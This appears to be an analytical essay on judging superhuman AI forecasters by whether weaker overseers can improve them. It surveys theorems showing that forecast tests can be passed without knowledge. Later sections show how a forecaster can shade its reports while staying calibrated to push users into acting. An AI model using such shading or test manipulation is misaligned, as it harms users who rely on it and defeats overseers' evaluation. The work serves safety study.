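# Unimprovability by weaker observers as a standard for evaluating superhuman AI forecasters

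## What it means that an observer cannot improve a forecaster

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome is still unknown, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. People who act on an AI system's forecasts need some way to judge them. They can compare its forecasts with their own as long as the system is no better at forecasting than they are, but once it is better, they learn little from a disagreement, because the most likely explanation is that they are wrong.

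An overseer can judge the system only by its record. She can check whether it rained, but not whether the true probability of rain was 0.7 or 0.3, because a single rainy day is compatible with both. She also cannot look up the system's *belief*, which is the probability it would act on. The record contains the system's *report*, which is the probability it states, but not its belief, and the two can differ.

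One test of a forecaster requires only its reports and the outcomes. The overseer asks whether anything she can compute from what she sees would make the forecasts more accurate. If nothing would, the forecaster is *unimprovable* for her. People may have no stronger test for an AI that forecasts better than they do, so it matters how much passing establishes, and whether a system that passes could still be systematically wrong, withhold what it knows or skew its reports.

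### Scoring a forecast

The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and p is the reported probability. The difference y − p is the *residual*. The Brier score is the mean of the squared residuals, so lower is better. A forecaster that always reports 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, and one that correctly predicts every outcome with certainty scores 0.

The score splits into two parts. Take all the occasions on which the forecaster reports p, and let c(p) be the share of them on which the event happened. Then

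Brier score = mean of (p − c(p))² + mean of c(p)·(1 − c(p)).

The first part is calibration error. A forecaster is calibrated when the event happens on about 70% of the occasions on which it reports 0.7, and likewise for every other number it uses. The second part, refinement, measures how much uncertainty is left once the forecaster has sorted the occasions into groups. Suppose it rains on 70% of days. A forecaster that reports 0.7 every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Another forecaster reports 0.8 on half the days and 0.6 on the other half, and it rains at those rates. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores a slightly better 0.20. Calibration alone is weak evidence of knowledge, and a forecaster can even be calibrated without knowing anything about the events it forecasts.

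The Brier score also has a property that bears on honesty. A forecaster with belief b that reports p expects a score of

b·(1 − p)² + (1 − b)·p² = b·(1 − b) + (p − b)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when p = b. The forecaster therefore expects its best score when it reports its belief, and statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The guarantee no longer holds if the report affects the outcome, as a published forecast of a bank run might. It also covers only the score. If the report will sway a decision in which the forecaster has an interest, the forecaster may accept a slightly worse score to influence that decision. Such a report is *shaded*, and light shading worsens the score very little. With a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.6 worsens the expected score by 0.01, and reporting 0.68 worsens it by 0.0004.

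### Epistemic efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest theorists of AI alignment, gave the informal version of unimprovability the name *epistemic efficiency*. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts, an efficient agent is one that "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". The definition holds relative to a particular observer and within a particular domain. (Instrumental efficiency is the counterpart for strategies: the observer cannot think of a better plan for the agent's goals than the one it picks.)

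The entry's main example is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence's estimate will be off, perhaps by a lot. But a person should not expect to predict that it will be 10% too high, because the system could follow any reasoning that led the person to that prediction and correct its estimate.

The closest everyday analogy is the price of a heavily traded share, which can be badly wrong and can fall sharply next month. Still, according to Arbital, anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% moves in the shares of S&P 500 companies over a month is mistaken, and anyone who claims to improve on an efficient agent's estimates deserves at least as much scepticism. The entry also warns that steady profits from a simple strategy of selling options are suspect, because occasional large losses may wipe them out.

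That warning also applies to people who correct forecasts. Suppose a forecaster correctly reports a probability of 0.02 for each of a set of rare events. An observer who rounds these reports down to zero improves the score by 0.0004 each time nothing happens and worsens it by 0.0396 each time an event occurs. Rounding worsens the score on average, but over thirty independent questions it is more likely than not that none of the events will occur, and the observer will then think he has found a bias.

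An observer can predict the direction of most of a forecaster's errors and still be unable to improve the forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster reports 0.9, the residual is +0.1 nine times in ten and −0.9 the tenth time. Anyone can predict that the outcome will probably be above the report, but the average residual is zero, so this prediction gives the observer no way to improve the forecast. Efficiency requires only that the observer cannot predict a nonzero average error.

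Whether a chess program counts as efficient depends on the observer. Arbital's entry treats a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, but does not extend this to a grandmaster with hours to think. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* describes people as unable to detect, personally and without machine assistance, any systematic departure from the moves that lead to winning. The qualification about machine assistance matters because the same player can detect more with a second engine.

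### The residual condition

To make the definition exact, replace the observer with a list of the things she can compute. Let x stand for everything she sees about an occasion before the outcome arrives: the question, the report, the date, perhaps a pressure chart. A test is a function h that turns x into a number. The *auditor class* H is the set of tests she can run, and her computing power, her information and her access to the system set its limits. Scale each test so that its mean square is 1, since otherwise she could break any bound by multiplying a test by a thousand. The forecaster meets the residual condition for H when, for every h in H,

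|E[h·(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where E stands for the average over occasions and ε is some small number. Nothing she can compute, in other words, rises and falls with the forecaster's errors by more than a trifle. If h picks out Mondays, the condition limits how far the reports can run too high or too low on Mondays. If h picks out the occasions on which the report was 0.7, the condition is calibration at 0.7.

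This turns out to be the same thing as unimprovability. Suppose that for some test, scaled or not, E[h·(y − p)] = α. The observer can replace p with p + t·h, for any number t she likes, and the new score is

E[(y − p − t·h)²] = E[(y − p)²] − 2tα + t²·E[h²].

The best choice is t = α/E[h²], which lowers the score by α²/E[h²]. If a corrected forecast lands below 0 or above 1, she moves it to the nearer end, which cannot raise the score. So she can use any test that detects the residual to improve the forecast.

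Conversely, suppose the observer has a corrected forecast p′ that scores better than p by γ. Take her correction, h = p′ − p, as the test. Expanding the square gives 2·E[h·(y − p)] = γ + E[h²], which is positive, so the test detects the residual y − p. With tests scaled to a mean square of 1, the forecaster meets the condition exactly when no multiple of any test in H would lower the Brier score by more than ε². For ε = 0.05, that limit is 0.0025.

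Suppose a forecaster reports a 0.7 chance of rain on half the days of the year, and it rains on 60% of those days. The observer has noticed that these are the days when the wind is in the east, so her test h is 1 on east-wind days and 0 on the others. The mean residual on east-wind days is −0.1, so over the whole year α = 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, while E[h²] = 0.5. The best multiple is t = −0.1, which means lowering the report to 0.6 on east-wind days, and the gain is 0.05²/0.5 = 0.005. Computing the scores directly gives the same gain, since the expected score falls from 0.25 to 0.24 on east-wind days, which are half of all days.

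A gain of 0.005 is small and takes a while to detect. The residual on a single east-wind day has a standard deviation of about 0.49, so the observer needs roughly a hundred such days before a mean of −0.1 is two standard errors from zero. Collecting them takes more than six months of daily forecasts, or about two years if the forecaster answers a hundred questions a year. It takes longer if she has tried many candidate tests, because some of them will look good by luck.

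During the other half of the year, when there is no east wind, the forecaster also reports 0.7, and it rains on 80% of days. Across the whole year it rains on 70% of days, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. An auditor who has only the reports and outcomes cannot improve the forecast, because the report never changes, so any test based on the report alone is a constant, and the mean residual is zero. An auditor who also has a weather vane can improve the score by 0.01, so a claim that a forecaster is unimprovable needs to specify the observer.

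### Whether an able system would correct itself

A very capable forecaster should be expected to meet the condition because, as in the star example, it can predict and remove any bias that people can predict. A commenter on Arbital's entry turned this argument into a short proof by contradiction. The proof assumes that an AI removes every bias it has detected, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting the remaining errors in its own predictions. If people could predict one of those errors, the system could too. It would then have detected a bias without removing it, which contradicts the first assumption.

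The proof depends heavily on both assumptions. It requires the system to catch every pattern in its own errors that any person could catch. This is stronger than predicting those errors better than people do on the whole. The proof also requires shared information, because an overseer who holds a memo that the system has never seen may foresee errors that no amount of ability would remove. Arbital's entry states a similar condition, that efficiency requires the agent to be able to learn a model at least as predictively accurate as any that a human or human institution uses.

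The entry's own remarks on companies supply a counterexample to the assumption that a known bias is soon corrected. A company's share price often jumps when the company fires its chief executive or gives up a policy that many people in the market had known for years to be a mistake. The mistake lasted because they could not profit by correcting it. A trader who spots an error in the share price, however, can bet against it, and the bet moves the price. Companies have few such ways to correct errors internally. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points to their lack of internal prediction markets, which could pool what employees know about events that will soon resolve. An AI system might resemble either the share price or the company. Its network could contain information that would improve a forecast but does not reach the output, and the concept of ability does not settle whether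 this happens.

Suppose both assumptions hold anyway. They concern the system's belief, while the overseer scores its report. With b for the belief, the residual splits:

y − p = (y − b) + (b − p).

Self-correction works on the first term but not on the second, the shading. The system has no error to repair there, because it knows exactly how far its report is from its belief. An overseer who finds that the reports run high on east-wind days cannot tell whether the system believes 0.7 and is mistaken or believes 0.6 and reports 0.7, because both produce the same record.

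The residual condition gives some protection against shading. If the belief is the best estimate that the system's information allows, an observer who could compute the shading term could add it back and lower the Brier score by the term's mean square. For shading of 0.1 on half of all days, she would lower the score by 0.005, the same amount as for the honest mistake. She cannot correct any part of the shading that does not vary with anything in H.

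The self-correction argument also doesn't apply to errors that nobody can foresee. A system might overestimate the hydrogen in every star by 10% because of a flaw in physics that neither it nor any human has found. Its errors would be large and all in one direction, but it would still be efficient relative to humanity. If someone could count the atoms in a few stars, the pattern would soon become foreseeable, and the system would have to correct it or stop being efficient. Rain forecasts get that kind of feedback every day, but for forecasts about the far future or one-time events, it may arrive too late to be useful.

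### How much turns on the threshold

According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, the point of defining such properties is to predict which cognitive thresholds lead to which real-world abilities. A commenter on the efficiency entry doubted that epistemic efficiency is an important threshold, having seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rely on it. The commenter wrote that being efficient relative to someone roughly means being smarter than that person in every way, whereas the systems under discussion are usually smarter in only some ways. In the commenter's view, neither the safety problem nor economic value seems to change in kind when humans lose their last advantage, and the threshold is fundamental only to how hard it becomes for humans to do anything useful. Efficiency would then be sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. The commenter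 also thought that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier, and was willing to assume it relative to an average college graduate as a first step.

A reply in the same discussion defended the concept on more modest grounds. It argued that efficiency is a very plausible result of enough cognitive power, has precedents in market prices and game-playing programs, and separates superintelligences from weaker things such as corporations. It added that the concept gives a compact answer to people who predict that a powerful AI will believe or do something for a reason a human could already see is poor. The reply conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

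The objection seems right about general claims of when AI becomes dangerous. But when an overseer evaluates a forecaster, she wants to know exactly what the commenter treats as the one exception, which is how hard it is for people to contribute anything useful. The system does not need to be smarter than she is in every way. The residual condition applies to one auditor class and one set of questions at a time, so a forecaster may well meet it on rainfall and fail it on elections. The objection still gives the overseer a reason for caution when a forecaster passes. She has run out of corrections, but she would need some further argument to conclude that the forecasts deserve her trust.

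### Unimprovable, accurate and honest

Unimprovability, accuracy and honesty are easy to confuse. A forecaster is unimprovable for H if no test in H yields a correction worth more than a small stated amount. It is accurate if its Brier score is low, or at least close to the best that the available information allows. It is honest if its reports match its beliefs.

The forecaster that reports 0.7 every day shows that unimprovability, accuracy and honesty are different properties. An overseer who cannot observe the wind cannot improve its forecasts, although it scores 0.21 and a forecaster that used the wind would score 0.20. If the system never learned that the wind matters, it is honest, because 0.7 is what it believes. If it did learn this, each report differs from its belief by 0.1, too high on half the days and too low on the other half. The overseer cannot tell which is true, because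 she sees the same forecasts and the same weather in both cases. If she had a weather vane, she could improve the forecasts even of the system that never learned about the wind and reports exactly what it believes.

The claims are equivalent only when H is rich enough to use everything the system knows. If no auditor in such a class can improve a forecaster, the forecaster must be reporting the best estimate its information allows. Human overseers of a stronger forecaster have a smaller class, so an unimprovable report can differ from the system's belief by an amount that depends on what the class leaves out.

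## Theorems on whether a test can tell knowledge from its imitation

An overseer may find nothing to correct in a forecaster that knows nothing, if the forecaster chooses its reports to pass her test. Statisticians and economists have identified many tests that such a forecaster can pass.

In their standard set-up, a *tester* follows a forecaster over many days. Each day the forecaster reports a probability of rain, and then it rains or stays dry. The weather comes from a *process*, a rule that sets the probability of rain on each day given everything that happened before. The process could be a coin toss each day, a climate with seasons or a fixed list of wet and dry days. The tester does not know the process and rules no process out. At the end she applies a test, which takes the reports and the outcomes and returns a pass or a fail.

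An informed forecaster knows the process and reports its probabilities. The tester wants her test to *pass the truth*, which means that an informed forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the process is. She also wants the test to fail an ignorant forecaster, who knows nothing about the process but knows the test and can draw random numbers. A test is *manipulable* if some randomised strategy passes it with high probability on every possible sequence of outcomes. This probability comes only from the forecaster's random draws, so an ignorant forecaster using such a strategy can be confident of passing before seeing any outcomes.

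### Calibration without knowledge

The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who knows the process generating the outcomes will be calibrated in the long run, and so will pass a calibration test. Many people fail such a test. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave 65% probability to rosy scenarios that occurred 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that occurred 12% of the time.

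Those pundits were presumably not trying to pass a calibration test. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how a forecaster can deliberately pass a simpler test, which checks only that the average report is close to the share of rainy days. The forecaster keeps a running total of its reports minus the outcomes. It reports 0.5 on the first day, and from then on it reports 1 when the total is negative and 0 when it is positive. The total is then always +0.5 or −0.5, so after 100 days the average report is within 0.005 of the share of rainy days, whatever the weather did. The forecaster passes even though it reported certainty every day after the first and may have been wrong on any number of those days.

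Calibration is harder to fake, because the reports must match the outcomes separately for every number the forecaster uses. A deterministic forecaster cannot be calibrated on every sequence. For any such forecaster, there is a sequence in which it rains exactly when the report is below 0.5, so each reported probability differs from the observed frequency of rain by at least 0.5. This construction does not work against a forecaster that randomises, because the outcome cannot depend on a random draw that has not yet been made. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra presented a randomised algorithm that, on every sequence of outcomes, becomes calibrated with probability one.

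Calibration can favour the worse of two forecasters. In one of Foster and Vohra's examples, dry and wet days alternate. A forecaster that gives a 0.5 chance of rain every day is calibrated, while one that gives 0.1 before each dry day and 0.9 before each wet day is not, even though its Brier score is better (0.01 against 0.25).

A tester can demand more by checking calibration on selected days. If the weather keeps repeating two dry days and two wet ones, a constant report of 0.5 is calibrated on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days, but it is badly wrong on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. A *checking rule* uses the record so far to select which days to check. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster can satisfy every rule on any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One such list contains all the rules that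 a computer could carry out.

This bears on the residual condition because each checking rule is a test h that equals 1 on the selected days and 0 on the others. Given enough time, an ignorant forecaster can satisfy every such rule that a computer could run on past reports and outcomes. The theorem does not cover an overseer who has a weather vane that the forecaster cannot see.

When such a forecaster passes, an overseer still learns whether she could correct its record. The forecasts also have some value, since a calibrated forecaster scores at least as well as someone who knew the overall share of rainy days and reported it every day. But the overseer cannot conclude that the forecaster knows anything about tomorrow. As Foster and Vohra explain, calibration guarantees that at some distant date the forecasts will agree with the outcomes already seen. A stronger property, called merging,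 guarantees agreement with the outcomes still to come.

### The game against nature

Sandroni proved in 2003 that manipulability extends far beyond calibration tests, to every test that passes a forecaster who knows the true process and ends by a fixed deadline. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) gives a short proof that treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. The forecaster chooses a strategy ζ, which may be random, to maximize the probability of passing, F(ζ, μ), and nature chooses the process μ to minimize it.

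Imagine that nature has to move first and announce its process. The forecaster now knows μ, so it can report μ's own probabilities. The test passes the truth, so the forecaster passes with probability at least 1 − ε. This works for every process that nature could announce, and therefore

min over μ of max over ζ of F(ζ, μ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Nature gains nothing by drawing its process at random from several, because a lottery over processes is itself a process. Suppose nature flips a fair coin to choose between a climate with rain on 30% of days and one with rain on 70%. The probability of rain is then 0.5 on the first day and, if that day is wet, 0.58 on the second. A forecaster who knows the lottery can report these probabilities, and the tester has promised to pass such a forecaster.

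In reality the forecaster has to commit itself without knowing the process. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for simple games and Ky Fan extended, implies that this makes no difference. When both sides of such a game may randomise and the payoffs are suitably continuous, the order of moves does not affect what each side can secure:

max over ζ of min over μ of F(ζ, μ) = min over μ of max over ζ of F(ζ, μ).

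The right-hand side is at least 1 − ε, so the left-hand side is too. A single strategy therefore passes against every process, including every fixed sequence of wet and dry days, with probability at least 1 − ε or arbitrarily close to it. The forecaster no longer needs a different strategy for each process.

Rock-paper-scissors works the same way. A player who knows how likely an opponent is to choose each hand can always at least break even on average. The minimax theorem implies that a player without that knowledge can do the same by choosing hands at random with the right probabilities, which are one third each.

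A test that drops calibration and instead passes any forecaster with a low enough Brier score does not easily avoid the result, because the threshold is hard to choose. If the process is a fair coin, an informed forecaster reports 0.5 every day and scores 0.25, so a test that passes this forecaster must accept 0.25. An ignorant forecaster can get that score on any sequence by always reporting 0.5. Foster and Vohra make the corresponding point that a test using the logarithmic score would require the tester to know in advance how unpredictable the process is. Proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters, but they cannot certify a single forecaster when the process is unknown.

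Waiting longer does not help either. A test is *prequential* if it uses only the outcomes and the forecaster's actual next-day reports. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the impossibility to prequential tests that have no deadline but must fail a forecaster at some finite time if they fail it at all. In 2008, Eran Shmaya removed the finite-time requirement, showing that even tests that use an infinite record can be manipulated. The minimax theorem no longer applies to such tests, so Shmaya used Donald Martin's theorem about infinite games. The known exceptions are highly irregular tests whose existence depends on the axiom of choice.

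According to Olszewski and Sandroni, a test can have any two of three properties, but not all three: it passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, it uses only the record so far, and it resists manipulation. For example, a test that fails everybody uses only the record and can't be manipulated, but it also fails the forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

All these results assume that the forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds of each test the tester might draw from a set. Without the odds it is in a weaker position, since Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no strategy has a guaranteed positive chance of passing every test that uses only the record and passes the truth at least half the time. According to the abstract of *Efficient Testing of Forecasts* (2007), Sandroni's result also assumes that the forecaster knows in advance how many days the test will last. Secrecy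 therefore gives an overseer some protection, but it is less clear how much it gives against a system trained on the published literature about evaluating forecasters, since that system may guess the odds rather well.

### What a tester can give up

A tester can ask the forecaster for a complete theory at the start, meaning the probability it would report after every possible history, instead of only a daily report. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg first showed that a nonmanipulable test exists in this case, and Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) then constructed one explicitly in *A Nonmanipulable Test*. The tester begins with an infinite list of sequences chosen so that every finite history is the beginning of at least one of them. She gives the i-th sequence a neighbourhood of all sequences that agree with it up to some day. She picks a day late enough that the forecaster's theory gives the neighbourhood,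 leaving out the listed sequence itself, a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i). With the listed sequences left out, the neighbourhoods together have a probability of at most 1/2^k.

She repeats this for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails the theory if the actual outcomes lie inside the neighbourhoods for every k without being one of the listed sequences. A correct theory fails with probability zero, because 1/2^k shrinks towards zero. But the forecaster is certain to fail on some sequences, however it randomises among theories. These sequences make up nearly all the possibilities, in the topological sense of "large".

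However, a topologically large set of sequences can have low probability, which weakens the guarantee considerably. For any finite list of processes, an ignorant forecaster can find a random strategy that is very likely to pass under each one. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that no test that passes the truth can avoid this. The forecaster cannot be safe on every sequence, but it can still be safe on the sequences it considers likely.

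Human experts struggle to meet the demand for a whole theory because they cannot write down what they would forecast after every possible year of weather. An AI model can meet it more easily, because a tester with a frozen copy can invent a history, show it to the model and record its forecast. She can repeat this as often as her resources allow, but she cannot cover all histories, and the model may detect which ones are invented.

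A different concession is to assume something about the process. If the tester knows that it rains each day independently with the same unknown probability, she can require the same report every day and pass the forecaster only if that report matches the long-run share of rainy days. An ignorant forecaster would have to guess the probability. The game argument fails here because, when Nature chooses the probability by lottery, the chance of rain given past outcomes changes as outcomes come in. The resulting process violates the tester's assumption, so the test doesn't have to pass a forecaster who reports its true probabilities.

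*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) gives the general condition under which such an assumption makes finite testing possible. Pomatto imagines an observer who spreads her belief over the processes in the class and forecasts with the resulting average. The class is testable exactly when some way of spreading belief gives an average that is far from every process in the class. The test passes a forecaster that gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than this observer did. For a given sample size and rate of wrongly failing informed forecasters, some test of this kind is at least as hard to manipulate as any other.

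The same comparison is useless if the forecaster may announce any theory. Pomatto describes a simple way to cheat over, say, ten days. The forecaster picks one of the 1,024 possible sequences at random. It then announces the observer's theory, altered to give that sequence probability zero and spread the freed probability over the rest. Every other sequence is more likely under the announced theory than under the observer's, so the forecaster fails only if the weather follows the sequence it picked, a chance of 1 in 1,024.

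Sandroni and Shmaya examine the class of exchangeable processes, in which any two sequences of the same length with the same number of rainy days are equally likely. Such a process is equivalent to repeatedly flipping a coin whose bias is drawn at the start from some distribution. With any finite record, every test for this class that passes a forecaster who knows the true process is manipulable. With an infinite record, the tester can learn the bias from the long-run share of rainy days and infer from the forecaster's reports which distribution he claimed for it. Sandroni and Shmaya use these two pieces of information to build a nonmanipulable test.

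Their example shows that passing a test is different from forecasting well. An ignorant forecaster can learn to predict any exchangeable process. If it starts by treating every bias as equally likely, its reports approach those of an informed forecaster as outcomes come in, but the infinite test can still detect its ignorance. If the process may be anything at all, an ignorant forecaster cannot learn to predict it, yet can pass every prequential test that passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities.

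A tester with a prior, meaning her own probabilities over the possible processes, does not need to exclude any process. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that under general conditions she can then distinguish informed from ignorant forecasters with high probability according to her prior. Her test fails some informed forecasters, but on processes whose true probabilities she would quickly have learned herself. This seems a minor drawback, since she least needs an expert in those cases. It is harder to find a prior or a class of processes that she is justified in assuming. That may be possible for radioactive decay or rainfall, but much less so for elections and wars.

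### Rivals and payments

With two forecasters, a tester can ask the easier question of which one is better. In 2008, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed multiplying the probabilities each forecaster gave to what actually happened and comparing the products. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019), if one forecaster knows the process generating the outcomes, either this comparison identifies that forecaster or the two sets of forecasts were close.

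Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart's *cross-calibration* test groups days by the combination of forecasts made. With two forecasters, the tester might collect all the days on which one reported 0.7 and the other 0.4, and check how often it rained. At most one of them can be calibrated on those days. An informed forecaster passes whatever the others do. If an informed forecaster is present, an ignorant one can have a positive chance of passing only under a topologically small set of processes. The ignorant forecaster cannot prepare for this test as it can for ordinary calibration, because it does not know what its rival will report. Foster and Vohra observe that if it knew the rival's method, the rival would be part of a known test, and the earlier impossibility results would apply.

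These guarantees depend on at least one forecaster knowing the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in another paper that if none does, the forecasters can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. A comparison can also clearly favor a forecaster who is wrong. In an example from Kavaler and Smorodinsky, a fair coin determines each day's weather, one forecaster always reports a 0.6 chance of rain, and the other always reports 0.1. If it rains on five of ten days, the first forecaster has given the outcomes about 135 times the probability that the second has. *On comparison of experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes cross-calibration as ranking two forecasters only when one passes and the other fails, so here it would presumably reject both and name no winner.

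Comparing a superhuman forecaster with people only confirms that it forecasts better than they do. To learn more, an overseer needs a second system of similar ability. If both systems learned from the same data, they may share their mistakes. Cross-calibration also detects errors only where there are enough days on which to compare reports with outcomes.

Olszewski and Sandroni show that the threat of a penalty does not deter ignorant forecasters from a contract that informed ones would accept, if the contract depends only on whether the forecaster passes a manipulable test. Suppose the penalty for failing is 100 and the test wrongly fails an informed forecaster 5% of the time. The informed forecaster accepts the contract for any payment above 5. An ignorant forecaster can hold its chance of failing to about 5% on every sequence, so it also accepts for any payment above 5, even if it judges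 the contract by the worst case. Pomatto reports that Babaioff and colleagues found that contracts with more flexible payments can separate informed from ignorant experts exactly when the process must come from a class that is not convex, meaning that some mixture of processes in the class falls outside it, as with the coins.

### When computing power is limited

The minimax argument proves that a cheating strategy exists, but it does not limit how much computation the strategy needs. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test and a process generating the outcomes for which any ignorant forecaster able to fool the test must be able to solve computationally difficult problems. The test itself runs in time proportional to the length of the record.

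The 2006 version of the paper (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) explains the construction using prime factorization. The tester reads the first stretch of binary outcomes as a number m, and the rest as a list of its supposed prime factors. If the list is wrong, the forecaster passes. If it is right, the tester uses the reports to calculate the probability the forecaster gave that list after seeing m, and fails the forecaster if this is below ε. An informed forecaster can fail only if an event with probability below ε occurs, so the test passes the truth.

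An ignorant forecaster may face a process that writes down a large number followed by its prime factors. To pass, it must give those factors a probability of at least ε once it has seen the number. Anyone could then find the factors by generating random lists from its forecasts and checking them, which would take about 1/ε attempts. Checking is easy because it takes only multiplication and a test for prime numbers, but computer scientists doubt that an efficient method exists for finding the factors. Much commercial encryption relies on this difficulty. A harder version of the test requires the forecaster to solve any problem that a computer with a modest memory could solve in unlimited time.

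Fortnow and Vohra also prove that a tester with somewhat more computing time than the forecaster can always catch it. She simulates the forecaster to find a sequence in which it gives each day's outcome a probability of at most one half. If that sequence occurs, she fails any forecaster that gave it a probability below ε. Overseers of a superhuman system will rarely be able to use this method, because they would need more computing time than the system has. The factoring test suits them better, since a weak tester can check an answer that she could not have found. Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, consider tests that are computable, as any test must be for someone to run it. They prove that one such test accepts informed forecasters with high probability and can be manipulated only by a strategy that solves problems no computer program can solve.

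Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input (polynomial time). They prove that if nature is an efficient algorithm, then an efficient forecaster that knows nothing can, with high probability, pass any efficient test that the true probabilities would pass.

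Part of the explanation is that Fortnow and Vohra's theorem requires the cheating forecaster to pass on every sequence, including those no efficient process would produce, whereas Chung and colleagues' theorem requires it to pass only when an efficient process produces the sequence. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Fortnow and Vohra also describe an efficient process. It picks two large primes at random, multiplies them, and writes out the product followed by the primes. A forecaster that passes the factoring test on this process can factor such products on average, which would break many codes.

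That process starts with two primes, but the forecaster sees only their product. Both theorems can hold if nature in Chung and colleagues' theorem has no such hidden information and computes each day's probabilities from the public record. The first step of the game argument suggests why this would matter. When nature announces its process, the forecaster replies by reporting that process's probabilities, which it can compute efficiently if nature can compute them efficiently from the record. With the two primes, even a forecaster that knows exactly how the process works cannot compute the right reports in reasonable time.

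Real events fall between these cases. An election depends on secret plans, but the public record seldom both determines those plans exactly and makes them hard to compute. Computational difficulty therefore probably protects an overseer less in practice than the factoring test suggests. Foster and Vohra recommend scepticism when a forecaster passes a test far simpler than itself, and overseers of a superhuman forecaster will usually be in that position.

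### From ignorant forecasters to superhuman ones

Passing the test therefore does not prove that a forecaster knows anything. An AI forecaster could still show its knowledge in other ways, such as by consistently scoring better than competent rivals on the same questions. Ignorance would be a poor explanation for that record, because no strategy has a better expected Brier score than reporting the true probabilities. The theorems are about ignorant forecasters, and nobody seriously suspects a superhuman forecaster of knowing nothing.

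Sandroni and Shmaya note that the impossibility results show that manipulating strategies exist, but not how to construct them in practice. There are exceptions, such as the running total and the algorithms for calibration, but these adjust their reports in response to earlier outcomes. A system that has to answer a hundred questions before any of them resolves cannot make those adjustments.

Whether training would produce such a strategy depends on what the training rewards. Training on the Brier score rewards a system for using whatever information it has about each event. Training that rewards only passing a known calibration test does not, so the system could learn to imitate knowledge instead. This argument is about incentives, and the theorems do not describe which strategies training produces.

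A forecaster that knows a great deal can follow any strategy open to an ignorant one, if it has the computing power. These theorems therefore imply that it could pass any test an ignorant forecaster could pass, without revealing anything it knows.

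## How an informed forecaster can shade its reports and stay calibrated

A forecaster that knows more than its tester has little reason to hide anything unless it cares what people do with its reports. Many do. A financial analyst who earns a commission on a fund wants clients to buy it, and an AI system rewarded in training when users follow its advice may come to prefer reports that lead them to act. Such a forecaster can stay perfectly calibrated while withholding the useful part of what it knows.

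### Two kinds of day

Suppose an event has a 0.6 chance of happening on half of all days and a 0.2 chance on the other half. The forecaster knows which kind of day it is. A user sees only the forecaster's report and acts when it is 0.5 or higher. When he acts, he gains 1 if the event happens and loses 1 if it does not. When he does nothing, he gets 0. The forecaster wants him to act as often as possible.

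If the forecaster reports honestly, the user acts on half the days. The forecaster can raise that share by reporting 0.5 on all the 0.6 days and on a random third of the 0.2 days, and reporting 0.2 on the rest. Out of six typical days, it reports 0.5 on four, three with a 0.6 chance and one with a 0.2 chance. The expected number of events on those four days is 3 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 2, so the event happens half the time, as reported. On the other two days the chance is 0.2, which also matches the report. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and the user acts on 67% of days instead of 50%.

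The forecaster can't raise the share further without losing calibration. A 0.2 day falls 0.3 short of 0.5, while a 0.6 day exceeds it by only 0.1, so it takes three 0.6 days to balance each 0.2 day.

The extra action leaves the user worse off. With honest reports, he acts only on days with a forecast of 0.6 and gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on each, or 0.10 per day over all days. With shaded reports, the event happens on only half the days he acts, so his average gain is zero. With no forecast, he would know only that the event happens on 40% of days, so he would never act and would also gain nothing. The shaded forecasts are therefore worthless to him, even though they are perfectly calibrated.

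The Brier score worsens from 0.20 to 0.22. An observer who can tell the two kinds of day apart can recover the whole difference by changing each 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.2. One who can't tell them apart can't improve the reports, because all the days with a report of 0.5 look the same to her.

### What calibration allows

Jain and Perchet (2026, first presented in 2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, work out how far a forecaster can take this strategy. In their model, a forecaster knows the true probability each day and sends a report to a decision-maker, who knows nothing about the process and has no theory of how the forecaster chooses its reports. The decision-maker records the reports and outcomes and checks their calibration. If the average gap between the reports and the observed frequencies is within a margin, he believes the next report and takes the action that is best for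 him if the report is true. Otherwise, he ignores the report and the forecaster incurs a penalty. The margin shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but slowly enough that an honest forecaster almost always passes.

Their central lemma describes every pattern of reports that can pass in the long run, provided the process has stable long-run frequencies. The forecaster can depart from the true probabilities only by pooling days with different probabilities and giving them all the same report, which must equal the average of their probabilities. The result is called a *mean-preserving contraction*. In the example, reports cannot be above 0.6 or below 0.2 on any lasting share of days, because no average of 0.6s and 0.2s lies outside that range.

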